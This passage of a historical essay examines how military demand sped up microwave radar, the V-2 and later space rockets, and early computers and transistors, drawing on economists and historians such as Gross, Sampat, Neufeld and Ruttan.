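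Most radars of the 1930s used wavelengths of between half a metre and 13 metres, which made it hard to build a set that was both small and precise. An antenna can focus radio waves into a narrow beam only if it is much wider than the wavelength. The beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so an antenna ten wavelengths across gives a beam of about a tenth of a radian, or 6 degrees, which is about one kilometre wide at a distance of ten kilometres.

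| Wavelength | Radar | Antenna needed for a 6-degree beam |
|---|---|---|
| 13 m | Chain Home, as Watson Watt first proposed it | 130 m |
| 2.4 m | Freya, a German early-warning radar | 24 m |
| 50 cm | Würzburg, a German radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns | 5 m |
| 10 cm | Early magnetron sets | 1 m |

An antenna a metre across fits on an aircraft or a small escort ship. A larger one narrows the beam enough to separate two aircraft that a longer-wave radar would show as one.

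Engineers understood this well before the war, but their vacuum tubes gave only feeble signals at such short wavelengths. A magnetron generates microwaves. *On Tomonaga's Theory of Split-Anode Magnetrons* (2016) gives their frequencies as 10⁹ to 10¹¹ cycles per second, or wavelengths from 30 centimetres down to 3 millimetres. In early 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot of Birmingham University built a much more powerful type, the cavity magnetron. In this device, electrons circle in a magnetic field past hollows in a block of copper and set up strong oscillations inside them, much as breath across the neck of a bottle produces a note. The size of the hollows fixes the wavelength. British researchers did not really understand why the device worked so well, but they could see how it would improve radar.

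Britain was at war by then, but much of the groundwork dated from peacetime. According to *Radio frequency for particle accelerators* (2012), William Hansen had proposed the cavity resonator, a hollow space that sustains radio waves of a particular frequency, while working on a particle accelerator at Berkeley. Rudolf Kühnhold of the German Navy had tried 13.5-centimetre waves in 1933, and in 1939 a Japanese set using 10-centimetre waves detected ships five kilometres away. With so many people working at these wavelengths, someone would probably have built a strong enough source within a few years, even in peacetime. It is much less clear who would have paid to put it in thousands of aircraft.

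A history by MIT Lincoln Laboratory attributes Britain's lead in microwaves to the bombing of London. The dates don't fit. Randall and Boot had built their magnetron months before the Luftwaffe turned its main effort against London in September 1940, so if danger hurried them, it was the danger of a future attack.

In Germany, urgency held back microwave radar. As with the American centrifuge, people in a hurry stayed with the design they already knew. In January 1939 the authorities told researchers to concentrate on longer wavelengths, because they had no strong source of microwaves and too few technical staff. Early in 1941 Wilhelm Runge of the electronics company Telefunken proposed a 20-centimetre radar for night fighters. He was told that there was no time for experiments and that the company should build on its experience with 50-centimetre sets. The resulting radar had a disappointing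 range. German engineers turned to microwaves only after February 1943, when they recovered a British microwave set from a bomber shot down over Rotterdam. They had a copy ready for testing within six months, and by late 1944 they had largely closed the technical gap.

### From Birmingham to MIT

The British had the cavity magnetron but needed American factories to make it in quantity. In July 1940 their government, which also wanted better relations with Washington, proposed an exchange of technical secrets. The Tizard Mission, named after its leader, arrived in September with a magnetron. James Phinney Baxter, who wrote an early history of American war research, called the device "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores". Over three weeks the visitors and an American committee under Alfred Loomis, who had a private laboratory, planned a joint programme. They agreed to concentrate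 on microwaves and, on British advice, to put most of the work in one large civilian laboratory.

That laboratory opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 10 November 1940, months before anyone had signed a contract for it. Its founders called it the Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, to disguise its purpose. By January 1941 its scientists were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT, and in February, ten months before the United States entered the war, the Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft. The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people (Gross and Sampat, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, 2022).

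Moving from prototype to mass production was harder than the scientists had expected. They had planned to hand rough working models to manufacturers, but few companies had the skills or equipment to make radar, and those that did were busy with other war orders. Hundreds of subcontractors needed specifications, test equipment and trained engineers. The arrangement that eventually worked was for a manufacturer to send engineers to the Rad Lab to learn about a device and draw up plans, then make and test prototypes before setting up a production line. The Rad Lab's researchers followed the device into the factory. When the forces needed a few sets urgently, the laboratory built them itself.

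Research Corporation (2012), a foundation that supported some of the wartime microwave work, credits the Rad Lab with designing almost half of the radar deployed in the war, and values that radar at $1.5 billion. The laboratory cost about $100 million, according to Gross and Sampat's figures for MIT's contracts. The research therefore cost about a fifteenth of the value of the equipment that came out of it.

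Combat also taught radar's users some things faster than exercises could have. At night in January 1941, the Royal Air Force flew 198 sorties for every German aircraft it shot down. New ground radars that could guide a single fighter, a better airborne set and improved methods of control soon cut this to 47. But the fighting also disrupted production. German bombing and urgent demand for night-fighter sets delayed the 4,000 airborne radars for hunting submarines that the British had ordered in the spring of 1940.

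Fear of bombing had sped up the development of radar, but radar also made bombing more effective. By 1943, eight years after the first British test, British bombers were using a microwave set called H2S to find German targets in poor visibility. In 1945 radar fuses detonated the atomic bombs.

### How OSRD worked

The Rad Lab was the largest project in a much wider programme. On 12 June 1940 Vannevar Bush took Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of scientists to work on military problems, and the president approved it. The National Defense Research Committee started with eight members and no other staff. A year later Roosevelt made it part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which could also pay for engineering development and medical research. In a short summary of their work, Gross and Sampat count over 2,200 contracts between 1940 and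 1945, worth more than $9 billion in current dollars. In their full paper, which extends to mid-1946, they count over 2,500 and estimate that OSRD spent between ten and a hundred times what the whole federal government had previously put into research.

Bush and his colleagues decided at the start to pay universities and companies for research instead of building government laboratories. The United States had almost no precedent for this outside agriculture. Scientists had worried about losing their independence and politicians about losing control of public money, and only the prospect of war forced them to compromise.

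Ideas for projects came from OSRD's own specialists, the armed services and Allied governments. One of OSRD's sections turned an idea into a proposal with a plan, a likely contractor and an estimate of cost and time. The committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision, sometimes on the spot if a request was urgent. Officers sat on the committee and worked with the research divisions, so scientists learned early what the forces needed. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began in meetings between civilian specialists and officers who knew the problem in the field.

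OSRD chose contractors that could start quickly and do the work well, and gave little weight to cost or to spreading the money widely. Ten universities received more than 60 per cent of its research spending, and MIT alone received 23 per cent. A contractor agreed to investigate a problem and report by a certain date, but could choose the method. Contracts often ran for only about six months, and OSRD informally agreed to extend them if the work went well. Contractors usually started weeks or months before the paperwork was ready. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that OSRD also paid overheads, the general running costs of an institution, at a rate of 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms. This made it easier for institutions to lend their best people.

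Patents were the hardest part of the negotiations. The original terms let the government alone decide who owned an invention, and several companies refused to sign. They pointed out that they were bringing years of know-how to the work and could be barred from using their own inventions while competitors received licences. OSRD then offered a second set of terms, which gave the company the first right to patent and the government a free licence for military use. It kept the original terms where public money had paid for most of the equipment and staff, as at the Rad Lab, and returned fission research to them once a bomb looked possible.

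When nobody knew which approach would work, OSRD paid for several at once, as it did for uranium separation and antimalarial drugs. But for radar, once the magnetron existed, the main task was to refine a technique that everyone knew would work, and engineers mostly improved one set after another. Splitting that work between rival laboratories would have slowed it, because the parts of a radar set depend on one another.

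OSRD also stayed involved after a device left the laboratory. One office found manufacturers for trial batches. Another sent scientists to the front, because military testers without expert help often misused a new device or drew the wrong conclusions from it.

This account may be somewhat flattering, since it relies partly on the recollections of OSRD's leaders, who had their own policies to promote. Gross and Sampat acknowledge this, and they also record plenty of friction. The Naval Research Laboratory, which had built the Navy's first radars, saw Bush's committee as a competitor, and the military liaison officers changed so often that co-operation suffered.

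### After the laboratory closed

American radar research reached other users largely because the government declassified the results after the war and chose to publish them. A well-known series of technical books spread them to broadcasting, the radar industry and particle accelerator construction. In 1947 the physicist Willis Lamb used microwave equipment left over from wartime radar work to measure a shift of about one part in a million in hydrogen's energy levels, which became important evidence for the quantum theory of light and matter.

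It is harder to show that OSRD created industries that would not otherwise have developed. *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries* (Gross and Roche, 2024) is the fullest attempt. Gross and Sampat cite an earlier version of it when they state that OSRD had long-lived effects on the development of high-tech industry. They also find lasting effects on where Americans patented and in which fields.

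One objection is that OSRD funded places that would have prospered anyway. In the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Gross answered that microwave radar was a new technology, and that the main work took place in a new organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rather than in the existing radio industry. Cambridge also stood out less before the war than afterwards. These points weaken the objection but don't remove it, because OSRD chose MIT partly for the microwave specialists it already had.

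### Which features need a war

Gross and Sampat think OSRD is a better model for some modern problems than the Manhattan Project, because it worked on dozens of problems at once for several users. But they are cautious about copying it, because OSRD's users were nearly all military, and the armed forces could order a new device and train people to use it. Research on climate change has to satisfy countless households and companies, many of which already own equipment they would have to replace, and it requires far more international co-operation than the wartime alliance did. Research is also spread much more widely now, across thousands of firms and nearly 300 American universities, so it would be harder for one agency to direct.

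Much of the model has worked without a war. Government agencies adopted OSRD's approach to overheads and patents after 1945 and kept it in peacetime. Scientists and officers had already worked side by side at Biggin Hill in 1936. The US Navy paid for duplicate projects in 1938, when it secretly hired the Radio Corporation of America to build a rival to its own laboratory's radar and then tested the two against each other at sea. In 2020, in response to the Covid-19 emergency, the American vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed backed several candidates at once and built production capacity before it knew which would succeed.

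Other features, such as testing in battle, are harder to reproduce in peacetime. Britain might not have given away its most valuable radar secret if it had not been in danger of defeat. OSRD also had an almost unlimited budget and very little red tape, which legislatures rarely allow for long in normal times.

The supply of scientists may be the hardest thing to copy. By October 1941 OSRD's work had already involved 78 per cent of America's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists. Its first-year budget was only $6.2 million, so money is a poor guide to how much of American science it had redirected. Quiggin's objection about lost research therefore applies especially to physics. Many of these scientists had volunteered out of patriotism or fear of Germany while the United States was still at peace.

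## Rockets as weapons that only armies would pay for

Before 1945, almost nobody outside the armed forces had a use for large rockets. Their builders had no civilian industry to draw on, whereas radar engineers could draw on a radio industry that already sold to broadcasters and shipping lines. Rockets therefore show how military demand can advance a technology that civilian buyers would not have paid for.

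### Civilian money before the war

A liquid-fuel rocket, which burns a fuel such as alcohol with liquid oxygen, is harder to build than a powder rocket but more powerful and easier to control. Robert Goddard, a physics professor in Massachusetts, flew the first one in March 1926. He hoped to explore the upper atmosphere and eventually reach the Moon, and nobody could expect to make money from either.

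According to *The Long Space Age* by the NASA economist Alexander MacDonald (2018), Goddard received $447,057 between 1917 and 1943, slightly less than half of it from private sources. The Guggenheim family, his main backers, gave about $20,000 a year in the later 1930s. When one of his rockets climbed 2.3 kilometres, he got encouragement to go higher but no increase in his budget. In 1942 and 1943 the armed forces paid him about $205,000, mostly for rockets to help aircraft take off. That was almost as much as he had raised privately in the previous 25 years.

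Rich Americans willingly paid for the study of space. By MacDonald's figures, private donors provided about 97 per cent of American spending on observatories between 1820 and 1940. In 1928 the Rockefeller Foundation committed $6.55 million to the observatory on Mount Palomar, nearly 15 times Goddard's total. But an observatory's donor could expect a working telescope, while Goddard's backers were funding years of tests that might produce nothing useful.

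The German amateurs were even poorer. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005) describes a group at a disused site in Berlin that had no regular income and could not pay its engineers. The few outsiders who gave them money mostly wanted a spectacle. Hermann Oberth, the leading German theorist of spaceflight, tried and failed to build a rocket to publicize the film *Frau im Mond* (*Woman in the Moon*). The city of Magdeburg gave 35,000 marks for a rocket that would carry a man. That project began with an engineer who believed that the Earth lay inside a sphere and wanted to hit the edge. Arthur Rudolph, a rocket engineer who lost his job in the Depression, asked the Nazi stormtroopers, Germany's leading scientific foundation and several companies for support. All turned him down, and in 1933 he went to the Army, which gave him a contract.

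### Why the German Army wanted one

The Army's interest in rockets came from its artillery officers. Karl Becker, who ran the ballistics and munitions section of Army Ordnance, had worked on the Paris Gun, which fired about 320 shells into Paris from 125 kilometres away in 1918 but did little damage for the effort. Becker hoped that rockets could go further and carry much more, and he began studying them in 1929.

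In June 1932 the Berlin amateurs demonstrated a rocket for Becker. It rose less than half a mile and crashed about a mile away. Becker decided that the Army should develop rockets itself, in secret, and recruited one of the amateurs, a twenty-year-old student named Wernher von Braun. Civilian work on large rockets had been weak, and in Germany the Army put an end to it. By the end of 1934, Petersen writes, the Army had hired the leading members of the amateur groups or forced nearly all the groups to close.

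In 1936 Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge of the project, set the requirements for the ballistic missile that Nazi propaganda later called the V-2. It was to carry a one-tonne warhead 270 kilometres, with twice the range of the Paris Gun and a hundred times the payload. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first part of the flight and then coasts to its target without power. The Army opened a large research centre for the project at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in May 1937.

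Becker and his staff argued that Germany was in a missile race with other powers, but the historian Michael Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, found that they had no good intelligence to support this. The country they worried about most was the United States, where Goddard was working in the New Mexico desert with a few helpers. The Germans did not need to copy anything from him. In January 1941 his most powerful rocket produced 985 pounds of thrust, while the V-2's engine produced about 55,000, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Robert Goddard Was the Father of American Rocketry*.

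### From the first flight to London

Four days after Germany invaded Poland, the Army's commander-in-chief ordered Peenemünde to have the missile ready by September 1941 instead of 1943. The engineers missed both dates. A V-2 first flew successfully on 3 October 1942, travelling 190 kilometres, and Hitler approved production that December. In trials over Poland during the winter of 1943–44, missiles tended to break up as they fell back through the atmosphere. The Army first fired V-2s at London and Paris in September 1944.

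Dornberger later blamed Hitler's doubts for the delay, and popular histories repeated the charge. Neufeld estimates that the struggle for priority delayed the V-2 by at most a few months, or perhaps a few more counting the effect of the many other projects with the same top rating. The rest of the delay came from the difficulty of the work. This suggests that the rearmament of the 1930s did more to speed up the V-2 than the fighting did. By September 1939 the Army had already set the specification, built the research centre and ordered a factory.

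Haste also did some harm, as it had with the American centrifuge. The engineers kept a stopgap engine with eighteen small injectors because they had no time to perfect a single large one. The Army put labour and steel into a factory for a missile that had never flown, and Neufeld thinks Hitler was reasonable to question this.

Neufeld estimates that the programme cost around two billion marks, or roughly $800 million at the prewar exchange rate. That is well under half the cost of the American bomb, so Ord's statement that Germany spent more on the V-2 is hard to accept. But Germany's economy was much smaller, so the V-2 may have been as heavy a burden on it as the bomb was on America's.

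| Project | Paid for by | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goddard's rockets, 1917–41 | Mostly private donors | $240,000 |
| Palomar observatory | A private foundation | $6.55 million |
| V-2 | The German state | $800 million |

Even the largest private gift to astronomy came to less than a hundredth of what the V-2 cost.

### What the V-2 did and whom it killed

Germany built roughly 6,000 V-2s and fired about 3,000, mainly at London and Antwerp. Petersen counts nearly 2,200 that landed on the two cities. Neufeld says the rockets killed about 5,000 people in the National WWII Museum interview *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019).

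More people died making the missile. In the spring of 1943, the programme's managers willingly adopted a proposal to use concentration camp prisoners on the assembly lines. After British bombers hit Peenemünde that August, the regime moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany, where prisoners from the Dora camp worked in cold, filthy and brutal conditions. Neufeld told the National WWII Museum that up to 25,000 people died in Dora and its subcamps, nearly a third of those who passed through. He attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the V-2. Petersen puts the total for the camps at perhaps 20,000, including prisoners whom the SS sent to gas chambers elsewhere as unfit for work, murdered during the evacuation, or left exposed to a British air raid in April 1945.

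The V-2 was a very expensive way to bomb cities. A historian told HistoryNet that it carried one ton of explosive, perhaps a sixth of the load of an American B-17 bomber, and that its probable error was around ten miles. On these figures, all 3,000 missiles together delivered about as much explosive as 500 B-17 flights. Because the Allies could not shoot the missiles down, they did not tie up many guns and fighters trying. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who lived through the attacks, found the V-2 less frightening than the slower V-1 flying bomb, because anyone who heard the explosion knew that the missile had missed. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *V-2* (2008) quotes him to support the view that Germany had misspent scarce resources.

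Neufeld agrees, calling the programme probably the war's greatest technological achievement after the atomic bomb, but also its "most conspicuous waste" of scientific and engineering resources. He thinks it may even have shortened the war in the Allies' favour. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, cites an American estimate that making V-weapons in 1944 and 1945 cost Germany the equivalent of 24,000 fighters, when it was building 36,000 aircraft a year. But that estimate includes the V-1, and Germany by then lacked the fuel and trained pilots to use so many more aircraft. It is more plausible that the missile took electronics from other uses. Early in 1943 Dornberger himself said that making enough electronics for the missile would harm the radar programme.

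### How a failed weapon helped its successors

Neufeld also told the National WWII Museum that the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as a decade. The V-2 was a bad weapon because it did little damage for its cost, but later engineers cared about what its makers had learned. By 1945 its makers had built a pump-fed engine more than fifty times as powerful as Goddard's best, used gyroscopes to steer a missile at several times the speed of sound, and launched thousands of them.

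Peacetime buyers could have stopped at many points, such as after the failed demonstration of 1932, or in 1936, when they might have asked what use they had for a one-tonne payload. The German Army continued because it badly overestimated what a small number of missiles could do, and because the Nazi state was rearming with little regard for cost. As a result, Germany paid for research that no careful buyer, military or civilian, would have funded, and the countries that defeated it got the results for almost nothing.

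This kind of acceleration depends on a later customer. If no government had wanted long-range missiles after 1945, the V-2 would probably have remained a curiosity with some use in upper-atmosphere research. Neufeld's decade therefore reflects both the German programme and the Cold War, which gave other countries a reason to build on the German work.

### Engineers and missiles change hands

As Germany collapsed, von Braun and his staff arranged to surrender to the Americans. According to Ruttan, the US Army got most of the important technical staff and documents and almost all of the remaining V-2s, and the Soviet Union got most of the production team and some components. Weapons and Warfare recounts that the British borrowed some of the engineers and launched three missiles from the North Sea coast in October 1945 to learn how they worked. France also recruited German specialists.

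More than a hundred of von Braun's people went to Texas and later to Huntsville, Alabama, where they developed the Redstone, a larger missile related to the V-2. They came through Paperclip, an American programme that brought in at least 1,000 German and Austrian specialists by the 1960s. The Defense Department concealed some specialists' links to the crimes at Dora, and the records stayed largely hidden until the 1980s.

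The Soviet authorities moved their German specialists east in October 1946. In 1948 Soviet engineers under Sergei Korolev successfully flew the R-1, a close copy of the V-2. The authorities kept the Germans away from the most advanced Soviet projects and sent most of them home in the early 1950s, once they had learned what they needed from them.

Both the United States and the Soviet Union had rocket groups before the Germans came, as Neufeld points out, and the first American intercontinental missile, the Atlas, came from the Air Force and the aircraft company Convair, not from the German team in Huntsville. Ruttan's claim that early American missile capacity rested almost entirely on that team is therefore too strong. The V-2 gave both countries a very useful working design to study and improve, but a slightly larger V-2 could not have reached another continent.

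### Reaching another continent

The difficulty follows from an equation that the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903. If we ignore gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass ÷ mass when the fuel runs out)

The V-2 reached about 1.6 kilometres per second, with an exhaust speed of about 2 kilometres per second. An intercontinental missile needs to reach about 7 kilometres per second. At the V-2's exhaust speed, it would have to weigh 33 times as much full as empty, so fuel and oxygen would make up 97 per cent of its launch weight. Later engines burned kerosene at an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second, which lowers the ratio to about 10. Even that ratio was hard to achieve, so designers made the tanks extremely light and had the rocket drop engines or whole sections on the way up.

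Every kilogram of warhead requires many kilograms of rocket, so whether a long-range missile was practical depended on the weight of the bomb. The Nagasaki bomb weighed more than four and a half tonnes. By the early 1950s American designers had made much lighter fission bombs, but these were still too weak for a missile with poor aim. If the V-2's ten-mile error had grown in proportion to distance, it would have reached 250 miles over a range of 5,000. Better guidance could reduce this error enormously, but not to the few hundred metres that a small bomb needed against a protected target.

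Thermonuclear weapons, in which a fission bomb sets off the fusion of hydrogen, made accuracy less important. The blast's radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the yield. A one-megaton weapon has 50 times the yield of a 20-kiloton bomb, so it can miss by about 3.7 times as far and do the same damage. The first American thermonuclear device, tested in November 1952, weighed around 80 tons with its refrigeration equipment, and no missile could have carried it. Fifteen months later, a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised the Air Force to expect a one-megaton warhead of about 1,500 pounds. It also recommended relaxing the required accuracy from 1,500 feet to two or three miles, and Convair cut the planned Atlas missile from five engines to three.

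The timing of American funding suggests that the warhead mattered more than rocket science alone. The air force had cancelled Convair's first long-range missile project in 1947, although it already had V-2s and German engineers to learn from. It revived the work on a small scale in 1951 and gave it top priority only once a light, powerful warhead looked feasible. Better engines were also necessary, but the government paid for them on a large scale only when it expected to have a warhead worth delivering.

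### The same boosters in orbit

Reaching orbit takes only slightly more speed than an intercontinental flight, about 7.8 kilometres per second compared with 7. A missile with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second can make up the difference if its mass when the fuel runs out is about 23 per cent lower. Replacing a heavy warhead with a light satellite achieves much of that reduction, and a small extra rocket on top can supply the remaining speed.

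Korolev's R-7 shows the effect most clearly. Soviet designers expected a thermonuclear warhead of around five tonnes, so they built a very large missile. It flew its full range in August 1957 and put the 84-kilogram Sputnik into orbit on 4 October. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, weighed 14 kilograms. Because their warhead was heavier, the Soviets began the space age with a more powerful launcher than the Americans had.

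The United States could have launched the first satellite. Ruttan writes that von Braun proposed in April 1956 to launch one by the following January on the Jupiter C, which was developed from the Redstone. The Defense Department refused because President Eisenhower wanted the American satellite to look peaceful and had kept military launchers out of the programme. The Navy's new research rocket, Vanguard, rose a few feet on 6 December 1957 and burst into flames. On 31 January 1958, a version of the Jupiter C launched Explorer 1. In this case at least, politics delayed a civilian use of a military rocket that was nearly ready.

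### Would anyone else have paid?

Guidance had the best civilian prospects of any major missile component. Ships and aircraft already used gyroscopes to hold a course, and airlines later bought navigation systems similar to those in missiles. Peacetime engineers would probably have developed good gyroscopes anyway, though more slowly and with less need for extreme accuracy. Missile guidance also became an early market for microchips.

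Large rocket engines had much weaker prospects. Scientists wanted small rockets to carry instruments into the upper atmosphere, and air forces wanted short bursts of thrust for take-off. Neither use needed 25 tonnes of thrust, let alone the hundreds of tonnes that lift an intercontinental missile.

Heat shields had almost no peacetime market. A warhead that re-enters the atmosphere at 7 kilometres per second has about twenty times as much energy per kilogram as a V-2, and without protection it burns up. The Army tested a solution in August 1957, when it recovered a Jupiter C nose cone after a flight of more than 1,300 miles. The next important user was CORONA, an American spy satellite that dropped its film back to Earth in capsules. Communications and weather satellites don't need to return, so a civilian space industry could have started without heat shields, although astronauts would have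 needed them.

Useful satellites did find customers once they were in orbit. The US Weather Bureau had little to do with the first weather satellite before its launch in 1960, but within two years the Bureau was sending out daily cloud maps. In 1965 the Early Bird communications satellite offered 480 telephone channels, while the largest transatlantic cable of the American telephone company AT&T carried 256. AT&T had already paid for its own satellite, Telstar, but it went up in 1962 on a rocket whose first stage came from a military missile. Ruttan finds it hard to believe that even AT&T would have invested in developing the rockets.

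The armed forces were slow to pay for rockets built only to launch satellites. In 1946 the research organisation RAND proposed a satellite in a classified report that envisaged a launch in 1951. The report described the satellite's military uses, but no government took up the proposal in time to meet that date. Satellites reached orbit only after missile programmes had paid for most of what they needed.

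MacDonald is more hopeful about private money, since Americans gave observatories sums that, as a share of the economy, would amount to billions of dollars today. But he also says that the United States learned to launch spacecraft only after public funding arrived, at ten or a hundred times the scale of anything private donors had provided. The private rocket companies of the 2000s could draw on half a century of publicly funded engineering.

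Neufeld's estimate implies that if the Cold War had happened without the V-2, the first satellite would have launched between 1957 and about 1967. Without either, a telephone company, a group of scientific foundations or a government seeking prestige would have had to pay for large engines. Better electronics would have helped by making each kilogram in orbit more useful. A delay of twenty to forty years seems plausible, which would put the first satellite between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, but this is a guess about who would have paid and when. Intercontinental missiles would have come only when a government wanted them, and once civilian launchers existed, that government would have needed to add little more than a warhead, a heat shield and more accurate guidance.

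## The military as first buyer of computers and microchips

Computers, unlike large rockets, had likely civilian customers from the start, because insurers, banks and census offices already spent heavily on punched-card machines and could have used faster ones. Even so, the American armed forces paid for most of the country's early computers and bought many of its first microchips. It is hard to tell how much longer civilian customers would have waited for either technology without military spending.

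### Why an early buyer matters

A new product often costs more than the one it replaces and works less well. Learning by doing lowers the cost, as it did for the Navy's reactors, but somebody has to buy the expensive early units. Suppose the first thousand microchips cost $50 each to make, the cost falls by 20 per cent each time total output doubles, and civilian firms will pay no more than $10. The cost reaches $10 only after about 150,000 chips, so a manufacturer that relied on civilian buyers might never start.

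A missile programme will pay $50 for a chip because lighter electronics let a missile fly further or carry more. If the programme buys the first 150,000 chips at cost, it spends about $2.2 million, and every later customer can buy chips for less than $10 each.

The manufacturer could also have sold those chips for $10 from the beginning, losing about $660,000 that it could have earned back later. Firms sometimes take such losses, but this is risky if rivals can copy the product once it is cheap, or if nobody knows how fast the cost will fall. Military orders therefore make the most difference when the early losses are large or hard to predict, and little when the armed forces want something so specialised that nobody else will buy it at any price.

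### Calculators before and during the war

Several groups were building automatic calculators before the armed forces took much interest. Konrad Zuse began his first machine in his parents' Berlin flat in 1936, and in 1941, with some money from a German aeronautical institute, he finished a programmable one made from telephone relays. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, had a relay calculator in use by 1940. IBM, which made punched-card machines, was building a large electromechanical calculator for Harvard. John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, had the idea for an electronic digital computer in 1937 and demonstrated a small prototype in December 1940.

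In *Review article*, a critical review of Ruttan's book, the economist Jurgen Brauer (2007) uses Zuse and Atanasoff to argue that the war came along at the right time to sponsor research already under way. He is right that the idea of the computer did not depend on the war. The war even stopped some of this work. Atanasoff left for a Navy laboratory in 1942, his college never patented the design, and nobody continued the project. But his machine had only about 300 vacuum tubes and could only solve sets of linear equations. It is much less clear who would have paid for a machine with thousands of tubes in the 1940s, when many engineers doubted that so many could work together without constant failures.

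The British government paid for an electronic machine called Colossus because it urgently needed to read German messages. From early 1944, codebreakers at Bletchley Park used it to help break the cipher that protected the German high command's teleprinter traffic. Ruttan credits Colossus to a team under the mathematician Alan Turing, but the designer was Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer who had worked on electronic telephone switching before the war. The war brought forward a working machine, but secrecy then delayed its spread. The British had ten of the machines by the end of the war, dismantled most of them, and kept the project secret until the 1970s. A few of the codebreakers went on to build computers at British universities, already knowing that large electronic machines worked, but industry learned almost nothing from Colossus.

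The American machine ENIAC had far more influence, because the Army announced it to the press. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert built it at the University of Pennsylvania for the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, which needed tables to tell gunners how to aim. Mauchly had visited Atanasoff in 1941 to study his machine, and historians still argue over how much he took from it. Work on ENIAC began in 1943, but it was not ready until late 1945, after the fighting had ended. Its first program was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Ruttan gives an initial estimate of $50,000 and two figures for the final cost, about $500,000 and $750,000, an overrun that few universities could have paid for themselves.

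### Government orders and the first computer companies

ENIAC had no immediate commercial use. Eckert and Mauchly started a company in 1946 but could not raise enough capital, and in 1950 they sold it to the office-equipment maker Remington Rand. They brought several contracts with them, including one to build the UNIVAC computer for the Census Bureau. A second company, Engineering Research Associates, came out of the Navy's codebreaking work. It delivered a computer to the Navy in December 1950, ran into financial trouble, and also sold itself to Remington Rand.

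The armed forces paid for at least part of all 19 early American computer projects on a list that Ruttan reproduces. The list comes from a study of government support, so it may leave out private machines. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reaches a similar conclusion, that federal money paid for most of the country's early digital computers.

IBM had enough money to develop computers by itself but was cautious about selling them. In 1950 its president, Thomas Watson Sr., reportedly believed that the one large calculator on display at its New York headquarters could handle all the world's important scientific calculations. The Korean War persuaded the company to test the market. Early in 1951 it began a project called the Defense Calculator, after government agencies and defence firms sent letters of intent to rent one. Many withdrew when IBM announced a rent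 of $15,000 a month, but the company went ahead and renamed the machine the IBM 701. In March 1953 the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory received the first 701 installed outside IBM.

Some of the government's demand had nothing to do with war. Thomas Haigh's *Computing the American Way* describes how the federal government became the leading source of demand for office machinery and technical computing, beginning with the New Deal programmes of the 1930s. The Census Bureau would have wanted a UNIVAC whether or not the country had been at war. A peaceful United States with a large government would therefore have bought some computers, though probably fewer and at lower prices.

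### An air-defence network and what IBM learned from it

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the largest of these early projects. This Air Force network collected radar reports, calculated where enemy bombers were going and selected aircraft to intercept them. It grew out of Whirlwind, a computer that MIT had started during the Second World War as a flight simulator for the Navy. Whirlwind cost $4 million to $5 million, about ten times as much as UNIVAC, because it had to respond to events as they happened.

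By 1950 the Navy doubted Whirlwind was worth the money and wanted to spend less on it. That January George Valley, a physicist who led an Air Force committee on air defence, happened to visit the laboratory and saw that the computer might suit his project. The Air Force took over most of the cost. Whirlwind survived because the United States had more than one armed service with money for research.

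MIT's engineers considered five manufacturers and chose IBM to build the computers for the SAGE network. The first part of the network became fully operational in 1958 and the last in December 1961. IBM built 54 computers for it and earned about $500 million, according to Dr. Dobb's' *History of Computing #1*. It also learned how to quickly, cheaply and reliably make magnetic-core memory, which stores each binary digit in a tiny magnetised ring. SAGE's engineers linked computers by telephone line and let many operators use one machine at once through screens and keyboards. IBM drew on this experience to develop SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, which became fully operational in 1964. The National Research Council also credits SAGE and similar federal systems with significantly boosting early mainframes, the large central computers that businesses bought.

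Like the V-2, SAGE was more useful to later engineers than to the armed forces. Dr. Dobb's reports that it fell short of its overall objectives, and by the time the network was complete, the Soviet Union had long-range missiles, which interceptor aircraft could not stop.

SAGE also employed some 700 programmers at a time when the United States had only about 1,200. Civilian companies must have found it difficult to hire programmers in those years. In the longer run, the project probably increased the supply, because it trained people who later moved to other employers.

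Military buyers also influenced what computers did well. In the mid-1950s, weapons designers at the Livermore laboratory wanted a computer a hundred times as powerful as any in existence. Remington Rand developed one for them but built only two. IBM sold eight of a similar computer, Stretch, seven of them to nuclear, military and intelligence users. Both companies lost a lot of money, and with so few customers they had little chance to bring costs down through experience. Ruttan quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who thinks that very fast computers would have existed without the weapons laboratories, but that people would have agreed less about what "fast" meant.

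### The transistor

Vacuum tubes were bulky, hot and unreliable, so computers could not become small or cheap until something replaced them. The replacement, the transistor, was a private invention with a civilian purpose. Bell Laboratories wanted an electronic substitute for the metal contacts in telephone exchanges, and its research director explained this to the physicist William Shockley soon after Shockley arrived in 1936. Two of Shockley's colleagues, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, made the first working transistor in December 1947.

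The Second World War both helped and hindered the development of the transistor. Radar receivers used small crystals of silicon and germanium to detect microwaves, and wartime laboratories learned to make both materials much purer. But war work also took William Shockley of Bell Labs away from his transistor research for several years. Bell Labs had wanted such a device since the 1930s, so it would probably have produced one at about the same time without the war.

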